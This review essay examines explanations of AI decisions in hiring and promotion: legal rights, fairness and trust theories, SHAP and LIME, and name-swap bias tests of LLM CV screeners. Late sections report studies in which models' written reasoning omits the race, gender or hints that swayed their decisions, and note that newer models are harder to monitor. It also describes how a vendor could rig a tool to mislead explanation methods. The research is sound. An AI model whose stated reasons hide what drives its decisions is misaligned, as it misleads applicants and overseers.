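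The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October, according to EPIC. In an individual comment, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that people need the grounds of a decision, and not only categories of data, to challenge it. She also wanted records of what human reviewers had considered. If the warehouse applicant received only a list of data categories, she might see "employment history", which would be accurate, but not learn that three years were missing.

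PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported the rules' adoption on 2 December, but Staney noted a day later that they were not yet final. A bigger obstacle is the lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against the 2024 act in April 2026. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* reports. The governor signed a replacement act less than three weeks later, but the case continued. According to Staney, enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Only one official can enforce the replacement act, and that official must wait until the hold ends. Employers will still have to comply from 1 January 2027 unless the court also delays the act itself.

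## Why explanations are expected to raise acceptance

Employers who comply with these laws may hope that showing how a tool reached its result will also reduce objections from applicants and staff and help managers make better use of the tool. That hope depends on several separate claims, some of which psychologists had tested on human decisions long before employers used AI.

### The expected chain

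In the usual account, an explanation helps people understand a tool. Better understanding makes the tool seem fairer to the person it scores, or more competent to the manager who sees the score. That impression raises trust, which raises acceptance, and acceptance leads managers to make better decisions with the tool.

For an explanation to help the employee with the promotion score of 3.3, it has to be true, and she has to read it and be able to follow it. She might not be able to follow a list of 40 contributions to her score, and a fluent paragraph from a language model might convince her of something false. In Kalff and Simbeck's study, HR managers liked their dashboard more with an explanation but understood it less.

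An employee who understands the formula will think it fair only if she approves of what is in it. Her manager will think the tool competent only if the weights seem to reward the right things.

Trust depends on more than the tool. If the company broke its promises in the last bonus round, a clear formula may not restore much trust. More trust also doesn't change behaviour when people had to comply anyway.

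The last step holds only if managers follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their first answer in 72% of cases. Accepting its advice more often would have helped these people, but it would lead to worse decisions by managers whose own judgment is better than the tool's.

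Effects also shrink along a causal chain. Suppose an explanation affects acceptance only by improving understanding, which raises perceived fairness, then trust, then acceptance. If it raises understanding by 0.5 standard deviations, and each one-standard-deviation rise along the chain raises the next quantity by 0.5 standard deviations, acceptance rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Most experiments would be too small to detect that. A much larger effect would suggest that the links are very strong or that explanations also raise acceptance more directly, perhaps because people like being given a reason.

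### Fairness and the reasons people give

Organisational justice theory is about how fair people think an employer's decisions are. Early work dealt with distributive justice, the fairness of who gets what. Researchers later added procedural justice, the fairness of how the employer decides, and how respectfully it treats people in the process.

*The Perceived Fairness of Selection Systems* (Gilliland, 1992) applied these ideas to hiring. Its model lists the rules applicants expect a fair procedure to follow. The test should relate to the job and let applicants show what they can do, and the employer should treat everyone consistently. Applicants also want feedback, information about the scoring and evidence that the test works. Gilliland argued that a procedure that seems unfair may affect whether people accept an offer, buy the company's products or sue for discrimination.

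An explanation can satisfy the rules about information but cannot make an irrelevant test relevant. Gilliland's own experiment, reported in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to a Selection System*, fits this distinction. He gave 260 students one of three selection tests, which differed in how closely they seemed to relate to the job, and told some of the students why the test was suitable. He hired about half of them at random for paid work. The more job-related tests seemed fairer. The explanation appeared to influence the performance and job satisfaction of those he hired, and affected whether rejected applicants would recommend the employer. He mentions no effect of the explanation on perceived fairness in his summaries of the results, though the theory would lead one to expect it.

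Later work found clearer effects. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025) describes a 2001 study in which Gilliland and colleagues varied the reasons given in rejection letters. Some letters said the successful candidate was better qualified, and others attributed a hiring freeze to outside conditions. Both explanations raised perceived fairness and people's willingness to recommend the employer. The researchers thought that hearing about a better-qualified candidate made it harder for people to imagine how they could have got the job.

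Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the general claim for human decisions. *To justify or excuse?* (2003) covers 54 samples and finds that explanations strongly affect cooperation, retaliation, withdrawal and judgments of justice, with greater effects after bad outcomes. Excuses, which deny full responsibility for a decision, worked better than justifications, which accept responsibility and defend it. Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions*, combined 26 samples with 3,481 people. Explanations affected applicants' perceptions of fairness and of the employer, their motivation, and their performance on cognitive ability tests. The effects on perceived fairness were larger in real settings than in the laboratory.

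Those findings give employers a good reason to explain decisions, but they don't show that explanations raise acceptance by helping people understand the decision. An explanation can also be a courtesy. *Using Pre-Test Explanations to Improve Test-Taker Reactions* (McCarthy, Bauer and colleagues, 2017), a study of 269 working adults, found that explanations before a test affected respect and reassurance as well as transparency. A standard paragraph that software adds to 10,000 rejections might convey less respect than a recruiter's letter, although *Rejected by an AI?* found that explanations raised fairness ratings whether a human or an AI had made the decision.

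### Trust and usefulness

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something important. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to hiring software. People judge whether the other party is able, honest and well-meaning. That judgment affects their trust, which in turn affects what they do, such as how much weight they give a score.

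The tool's ability matters most to a recruiter, but an employee who is denied a promotion has more reason to ask whether the company is honest and means well. She can learn little about that from a list of feature weights.

Lee and See's 2004 theory of trust in automation holds that trust should match a system's reliability, not simply increase. A recruiter might rightly trust a CV score for a standard layout and doubt it for an unusual one, like that of the Denver warehouse applicant. A good explanation would lower his trust in her score. Researchers who measure only average trust could therefore mistake a successful explanation for a failed one.

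Hunsicker and colleagues propose that explanations could help recruiters notice inaccurate scores. Recruiters expect the scores to be accurate, and an explanation may direct them to the part of the CV that the tool misread. The mismatch violates their expectation, so they look more closely. In the experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, however, explanations led people to stay closer to inaccurate scores.

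Fred Davis, who developed the first technology acceptance model in the 1980s, argued that people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Later versions added social pressure and practical support, but not fairness. An explanation could make a ranking more useful to a recruiter who has to defend a shortlist, but it could also make the tool slower to use. The theory fits applicants less well because they rarely choose whether an employer uses the software.

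### How a clear explanation can reduce acceptance

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, dispute that trust requires understanding. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol works, but doctors and patients trust it because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. They imagine a simple, open and otherwise fair system for allocating donor organs, which anyone would trust less once they understood that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

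An explanation can reveal that a personnel tool uses a questionable criterion. An employee may assume that promotion depends on her work until she learns that years of service count for 20%. The explanation informs her but lowers her trust in the tool, which is a good result if the criterion really is unjustified.

Too much information can make an explanation harder to understand, and so less likely to raise acceptance. People have limited time and attention, so they may learn less from an explanation that lists every input than from one that names the two that mattered. But a shorter explanation may leave out the input that was wrong.

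An explanation can also persuade people without informing them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust in an AI's recommendations, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People may take reasons that match their own views as confirmation and explain away those that don't. If they see the tool's answer before forming a judgment, they may also start from that answer and adjust too little. For example, a recruiter who reads "strong leadership experience" next to a high score may see leadership in an ordinary CV.

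### Explanations that help people check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the recommendation. They look for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the earlier example of 100 promotion cases, only the manager whose explanation helped her spot errors achieved complementary performance.

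Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer. In all five cases where they could, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the 24 cases where they could not, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and none of the tasks was a personnel decision.

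Their main example is a maze. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. Feature importance can't be checked this way. A manager who knows that a candidate's sales raised their promotion score by 0.25 still doesn't know whether the candidate will lead a team well.

Some errors in personnel tools are easy to check. If a tool reports "two years of relevant experience", a recruiter can look at the CV and see that it lists five. A forecast that someone will perform well or resign within a year is much harder to check, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. Rankings are also hard to check, because an explanation of Anna's score alone cannot show a manager that she is better than Ben. Similarly, Fok and Weld conjecture that if an AI had to choose the maze exit with the shortest path, drawing only that path would not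 help people check its choice, but drawing the paths to all the exits would.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, theorize that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task unaided, many will follow the AI without checking.

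In five studies, 731 people had to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's path did not change how often people followed its wrong answers on a maze of 10 by 10 squares, but people followed them less often on a maze of 50 by 50. Highlighted paths, which are easy to check, reduced overreliance more than written directions such as "left, up, right". Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

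By the same reasoning, recruiters should be more likely to check explanations when checking is much faster than reading the files. Suppose a recruiter has 30 files that each take 20 minutes to read, or ten hours in all. If each explanation takes 15 minutes to check, he saves only two and a half hours and may well skip the checking. If each explanation links its claims to lines in the file, checking might take a minute per file, or half an hour in all. But errors were unusually easy to see in the mazes, since every wrong path went through a wall. A recruiter could check every linked line and still miss a qualification that the tool had overlooked elsewhere in the file.

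### Results that would support each theory

Several of these theories predict that an explanation will raise stated trust, so that finding alone cannot decide between them. More specific results could.

| Theory | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational justice | Rejected people judge the same outcome fairer with an explanation | Their judgments depend only on whether they got the job |
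| Trust that matches reliability | Trust rises for accurate scores and falls for wrong ones | Trust rises equally for both |
| Technology acceptance | Use rises when managers find the tool more useful or easier | Use rises although neither opinion changes |
| Revealed criterion | People understand the tool better and accept it less | Learning of a criterion they reject makes no difference |
| Overload | Understanding falls as explanations get longer | Longer explanations improve understanding |
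| Persuasion | An empty or false explanation works as well as a true one | Only true explanations raise acceptance |
| Verification | Decisions improve only where people can check the answer | Decisions improve just as much where they cannot |
| Cost of checking | Overreliance falls as checking gets easier or accuracy pays more | Neither change affects it |

More than one theory can be right, because they concern different people and different steps between explanation and acceptance. A letter explaining a decision may make an applicant feel better treated without helping the recruiter find mistakes. Experiments with a deliberately empty explanation would be especially useful, since they separate the effect of receiving a reason from the effect of its content.

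Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct decision. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. It makes little sense to call the banker's reliance on the AI appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other. They prefer to ask whether the banker followed whichever judgment was more likely to be right, the human's or the AI's. The same problem arises when two equally promising recruits turn out differently.

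### The case for explanation as a right

All these theories treat explanations as a means to acceptance or better decisions. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations anyway. She holds that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes only a tolerable burden.

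She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to plan around the rules that govern them, contest mistakes and unfair treatment, and have a say in what the rules are. This matters most in hierarchies they cannot reasonably avoid, among which she includes private institutions that distribute important goods. One of her examples is a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its results in deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

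Vredenburgh argues that the explanation people need depends on how they will use it. To plan, they need to know the rules and what generally causes success under them. To contest a decision, they also need the reasons that supposedly justify the rules. She illustrates this with Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a parent who could do this, and a score alone would not tell them what the employer had measured or why it mattered.

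On this view, the red sports car is a strong argument for explanation. The patient's trust collapses, but he now has grounds to object.

Cost is the hardest part of Vredenburgh's case. A simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, a detailed one may be unintelligible, and tailoring explanations to everyone would be expensive. She proposes that institutions describe their rules at a high level and give people free access to experts, who would help them as a union representative helps a worker understand a manager's policy and pursue a grievance. She points to an Australian system that calculated welfare recipients' debts by assuming that they earned their annual income evenly through the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could correct their debts without a detailed account of their own cases.

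She thinks less is at stake in one employer's hiring decision than in a credit decision, and she leaves open whether employers must explain most decisions in the labour market.

### Objections to the right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right to one. They argue that in most other cases an explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or worse than some other remedy.

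Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that people want explanations so they can judge fairness and control their own lives, but that opaque systems can hardly provide explanations that serve these purposes. She would judge the systems by their outcomes instead. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* argues that the right is feasible only with interpretable models, because explanations added to opaque models afterwards may be inaccurate or create misplaced trust.

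Checking overall outcomes is a good way to discover that a tool rejects too many women. It would not help an employee whose peer rating was mistyped, because one such error barely changes the overall figures. She needs to see the rating that was entered, and a short record of the inputs is often enough for that. This record is available no matter how opaque the model is.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) object that employers cannot always state their criteria in advance, because people making open-ended decisions discover what matters as they go. Requiring reasons that are both true and checkable would, they argue, make these decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to an explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases. Their objection seems strongest for decisions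 such as choosing a research director. It is weaker for a tool that applies one scoring rule to thousands of warehouse applicants, since the employer has already decided what to reward. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base the right on trust and informed consent, and reject the view that consent is a single, completed transaction.

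Others argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. Buijsman replies that when a person makes the final decision, the tool's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of that decision, as the hotel reviews showed. He also thinks the decision must be explainable even if the tool is not. An employer could meet that standard by using an opaque tool only to support a manager who reaches her own conclusion and can defend it without citing the tool's score.

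### Compliance and grounds for appeal

An employer who wants staff to comply and a worker who wants to appeal may need different explanations of the same decision. The employer could write to an employee who scored 3.3, "The colleagues we promoted had outstanding results, and the budget allowed only a few promotions this year." It could also write, "You scored 3.3 and needed 3.6. We recorded a peer rating of 3, and a 4 would have been enough. You can ask for a review until 30 June."

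Research on human decisions suggests that the first letter would cause less resentment. That letter praises the successful candidates and partly excuses the company, so the employee has little reason to imagine a different result. The second letter explicitly describes a different result. Counterfactual explanations may therefore make a rejection harder to accept.

If the company measures success by the number of complaints, it will prefer the first letter, even if both are true. But only the second letter would let the employee notice that her peer rating was really a 4. That would help the company too, since the error led it to deny her a promotion that its own rules required.

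## Tests of whether an explanation is true of the model

A letter that tells an employee what counted against her helps her only if it is correct. With the promotion formula, she can check the letter using a calculator. Nobody can do that for a model with millions of internal settings, so researchers test its explanations by changing an input, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

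*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail. It is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. In the paper's example, a language model compares two candidates for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills, and favours the woman by 74% to 26%. An explanation that mentions only her problem-solving skills would be incomplete if swapping the candidates' sexes changed the percentages, and unsound if deleting those skills left the percentages unchanged.

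### Changing only the name or the school

An employer could test its CV screener in the same way. It takes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. It then asks the tool for a decision and a reason on all 2,000. The results, invented here, might look like this:

| | Woman's copy invited | Woman's copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy invited | 300 | 20 |
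| Man's copy rejected | 60 | 620 |

The tool invites 36% of the women and 32% of the men. Only the 80 pairs with different decisions contribute to this gap. If the name made no difference, they should split about evenly, but the tool invited only the woman in 60 pairs and only the man in 20. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses McNemar's test for this kind of comparison. Here the test gives (|60 − 20| − 1)² / (60 + 20) = 19.0. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the name almost certainly matters.

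The employer then reads the reasons for those 80 pairs. The two CVs in each pair are identical apart from the name, so the tool's reasons are incomplete if they cite the woman's project leadership and the man's lack of leadership experience but hardly ever mention gender. The employer still can't tell which decisions the name changed. An LLM can give different answers to the same request (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026), so some of the 80 pairs would have received different decisions even with the same name. Repeated runs help to separate the name's effect from this variation. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put each CV through each model 20 times.

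Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymised CVs saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Schools are harder to test than names because a college may also signal prestige or region, and employers can have good reasons to care about education. *PopResume* (2026) therefore tries to separate differences due to job-relevant qualifications from those due to stand-ins for race or sex.

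A tester can also change the detail given as the reason for a rejection and see whether the decision changes. If the stated reason is that a CV doesn't mention SQL, the tester adds a line about SQL and runs the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers such as films. In one of three designs, supplying the missing fact changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The other two designs did not confirm this. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. These were mostly small models, but a recruiter can easily check for the same mistake by comparing a stated reason with the CV.

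### How SHAP and LIME can disagree

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, and *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known alternative. Both methods assign each input a share of one prediction, and neither needs access to the model's code.

A hypothetical screener gives every applicant 50 points and adds 20 for a relevant degree or relevant experience, but nothing extra for having both. Marta has both and scores 70. She would also score 70 with only one, and 50 with neither.

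SHAP calculates each input's contribution to a score by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. If Marta's degree is added first, it raises her score by 20 points and her experience adds nothing. If her experience is added first, the reverse happens. Each therefore gets 10 points, and together they account for the full 20-point difference between Marta and an applicant with neither.

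LIME scores altered copies of Marta's CV, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the original has a weight of 1, the two copies with one item missing have 0.5 each, and the copy with both missing has 0.1, the best-fitting formula gives 4 points each to the degree and the experience, for a total of 8 instead of 20. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) notes that LIME, unlike SHAP, does not guarantee that the shares add up. With equal weights for all four versions, LIME would also have given 10 points to each. The disagreement in Marta's case therefore comes from the weighting, a setting that she and the recruiter would probably never see.

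Deleting one item at a time would suggest that neither matters, since Marta keeps her 70 points either way. A name test can fail for the same reason. If a CV also mentions a women's football club, changing only the first name may not change the decision, even if the tool responds strongly to gender.

Real tools have more inputs, and with 20 there are over a million combinations to score, so SHAP programs usually approximate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the original approximation assumes the inputs are independent and the model is linear. LIME relies on a sample of altered copies, so an applicant who asked twice might get two different lists of reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this sampling makes LIME's explanations uncertain.

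Explanation methods can still expose a bad model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a program that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 92.4% accuracy. LIME measured how the predicted probabilities changed as it removed words and put them back. The results showed that the program relied on a quirk of that collection of posts and would fail elsewhere.

Later work has moved from calculating such shares to warning people about what they can't infer from them, as Günther and colleagues do with their explanation cards.

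### Neutral inputs that stand in for protected ones

A faithful explanation can also fail to reveal discrimination. Suppose a screener deducts 10 points for a career break, and 40% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have had one. Women then lose 4 points on average and men lose 1. The screener has no input for gender, so SHAP would give no value for it. The explanation for a woman who had a career break would correctly list the break, but no applicant's explanation would show the three-point average gap between women and men.

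Correlated inputs cause a second problem. To calculate the shares, the software often combines values that rarely occur together, such as an age of 23 with 20 years of experience. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores unrealistic applicants. A dishonest vendor could program the tool to apply a harmless rule to improbable combinations and a discriminatory one to real applicants. An explanation calculated mostly from improbable combinations would describe the harmless rule.

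LLMs can infer ethnicity and gender from ordinary details in a CV. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies, volunteering and activities to 100 anonymous CVs for jobs in Singapore. The 18 models they tested identified the intended ethnicity and gender very accurately. For ethnicity, most of the information came from the languages. The models' decisions also favoured CVs with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men.

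In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every CV the same language entry and varied only the other personal details. Nine smaller models still identified the intended background about 76% of the time. For the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. But the common effect of background on the scores was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model may therefore be able to infer someone's background without using it.

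Chen and Xiao also show how a test can create a bias. When they forced the models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, the models appeared to select minority candidates at 0.39 times the Anglo rate. The difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found differences, so forced choice alone does not explain their result. The two studies used different models, countries and personal details.

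### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin proposes avoiding these problems by using interpretable models, which need no separate explanation that might be false. For Marta's screener, the whole rule fits in one sentence, so nobody needs to choose between SHAP and LIME. An interpretable model can still discriminate, but if the rule deducts points for career breaks, a works council can see that and ask how many women it affects.

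One objection to simple models is that they give up too much accuracy. Lundberg and Lee argued that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often too complex even for experts to interpret, and presented SHAP as a response. Rudin's findings weaken the accuracy objection for structured data such as ratings, but not for free text. An employer who relies on this objection should be able to show, using its own data, that the complex tool predicts job performance better than a short formula does.

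The other reply is that the best tools belong to vendors who won't disclose how they work. Their secrecy is understandable, since rivals could copy a published formula and applicants could tailor their CVs to it. But this obstacle is commercial, and a large customer could make disclosure a condition of the contract. Even without disclosure, an employer can run a name test if the vendor allows it to submit artificial CVs.

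A compromise is to have an LLM extract the facts from each CV and then score them with a published formula. Roy and colleagues asked four LLMs to mark which qualifications each CV contained. All four reliably detected added qualifications, but when the researchers removed three required ones, detection rates ranged from 26% to 87%. So even a clear formula might credit applicants with skills they don't have. A recruiter could check for this by comparing the extracted facts with the CV.

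### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

Karvonen and Marks tested whether hiring bias shows up in an LLM's written reasoning. They took 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several whose internal settings are public. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

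With a simple request, the instructions worked, and the racial gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For one model, Mistral Small, the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The largest gap in any of the main comparisons was about 12 points. The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even when the researchers removed the language about diversity from the company description.

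When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had to reason in writing before deciding, the racial gap disappeared for one company's description. It returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs where changing the name or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that its reasoning did not acknowledge those factors in any of these cases.

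Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal activity. An LLM represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers for texts about Black people and texts about White people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction. They did the same for men and women. Every CV has a position along each direction. If the two groups' averages were at 2 and 6, the intervention would move every CV to 4 and leave the rest of its representation unchanged.

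This reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The researchers had derived the directions from artificial texts that stated or implied people's race and gender, but the intervention also reduced the effect of the college line. That suggests the models were inferring race from the college and not only responding to its prestige. The intervention also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't normally have. The experiments also mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screener would use.

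### What later tests have found

Karvonen and Marks chose which biases to look for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated that step in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). One LLM reads a small sample of CVs and proposes details that might matter. Another writes versions of each CV with and without the detail, and the researchers test whether the decision changes. They report a detail as an unmentioned bias if it has a significant effect but the model being tested cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

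A test of seven models on 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions found gaps of about 3 to 5 points that the models did not mention. Five models favoured women, and five favoured candidates whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. One, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description didn't ask for languages. The evidence is stronger for some biases than for others, since about a third of the effects detected across hiring, loans and university admissions had confidence intervals that included zero.

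Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models' did. One detail related to race appeared in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. That makes Grok easier to monitor, but mentioning someone's race doesn't prove that it affected the decision. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned a person's background and described it as irrelevant.

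The result of a bias test also depends on the model's age. Gao and colleagues compared 14 models using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. Most later models also favoured women, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same in Japanese, with Japanese CVs. An employer's audit may therefore be out of date as soon as the vendor switches models.

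A test's result also depends on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five LLMs to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in several male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of this gap came from wording the researchers had deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. An employer that tested only interview invitations might conclude that its tool favours women and miss that it also suggests lower salaries for them.

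Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes, but some individual scores differed greatly. After they removed two required qualifications from an IT candidate's CV, one model scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78, although both had scored 85 before. They picked out such cases afterwards, and among thousands of scores some large differences will arise by chance. They also found that the models' justifications often did not match their decisions.

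Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. Written reasoning removed a racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, but Tan and colleagues found that requesting a short rationale increased disparities for some models. An employer should therefore test the tool with explanations switched on if recruiters will use it that way.

### The case that stated reasons are informative

Earlier studies gave little reason for general trust in LLMs' explanations of their own answers. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the data. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with a similar case.

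In one of the study's seven datasets, a model judges whether an employee is likely to leave soon, based on facts such as salary, overtime and commute. Other LLMs then predict its answer for a similar employee, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

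Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information unavailable to other models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

This is compatible with the hiring results. If a name changes 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that covers everything except the name could still predict the other 96. It would help readers understand what the tool usually rewards, but it wouldn't help them find that bias. The predictors were also LLMs, so the study doesn't show whether a recruiter would use the explanations the same way.

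### Written reasoning and internal readings in late 2026

Many newer LLMs write a long chain of reasoning before a shorter final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 such models by adding misleading hints to questions. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it. Someone who saw only the final answers would have missed the influence in about two-thirds of cases. Applicants and recruiters are usually in that position, because a rejection letter or dashboard shows a short reason at most.

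More capable models may reveal less of their reasoning in what they write. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's researchers are therefore working more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. In one method, Anthropic trains Claude to translate that activity into readable text, but the translation is itself an explanation, and someone has to test whether it is true. Another Anthropic study found content in Claude's internal activity that does not appear in its output.

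### What an employer or regulator can learn

Most large employers could run a name test. If a tool favoured one group in 4.5% of CV pairs and the other in 1.5%, a test of about 520 pairs would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The employer should test the complete system, including its own instructions and company description, because those details created the bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. A regulator could ask for the results, the model version and the reasons the tool gave for each pair in which its decision changed.

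The same method can check an explanation for one person. The company could correct the layout of the warehouse applicant's CV, which hid three years of experience, and run the CV again. If her score rose from 58 to 74, the missing years would explain the low score. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, this result would be much better evidence than a fluent written explanation.

Testing can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but it checks only the details that someone thought to change. If nobody tests for age, an explanation can pass even though it omits a bias against older applicants.

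These tests compare an explanation with a model and involve no applicants or recruiters, so they don't measure acceptance. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people tend to find LLMs' explanations of their own answers convincing, whether or not the explanations are accurate. A rejected applicant may be satisfied with a sensible but false explanation, such as a lack of leadership experience. If the company truthfully told him that a woman with the same CV would have got an interview, the explanation would be faithful but would give him good reason to reject the tool.

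## Experiments with applicants and workers who are judged by AI

Researchers test how people react to explanations by giving randomly chosen groups different explanations, or none, for the same kind of decision. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise similar, so a difference in their average reactions probably comes from the explanation. Most of these experiments ask participants to imagine the decision. In the two where participants could earn money from the decision, explaining the process had no clear effect.

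### Delivery workers in China

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2026), in *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, report an experiment with 1,107 workers from a major food delivery platform in China. They varied the explanation of an AI's decision in two ways. It was either factual, stating which factors produced the outcome, or counterfactual. It was also either local or global. These invented messages about priority for peak-hour orders show the four combinations:

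| | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Global | "Riders get priority if they deliver at least 85% of their orders on time." | "Riders who lost priority would have kept it with more orders on time." |
| Local | "You lost priority because you delivered 32 of your 40 orders on time, which is 80%." | "You would have kept priority if you had delivered 34 of your 40 orders on time." |

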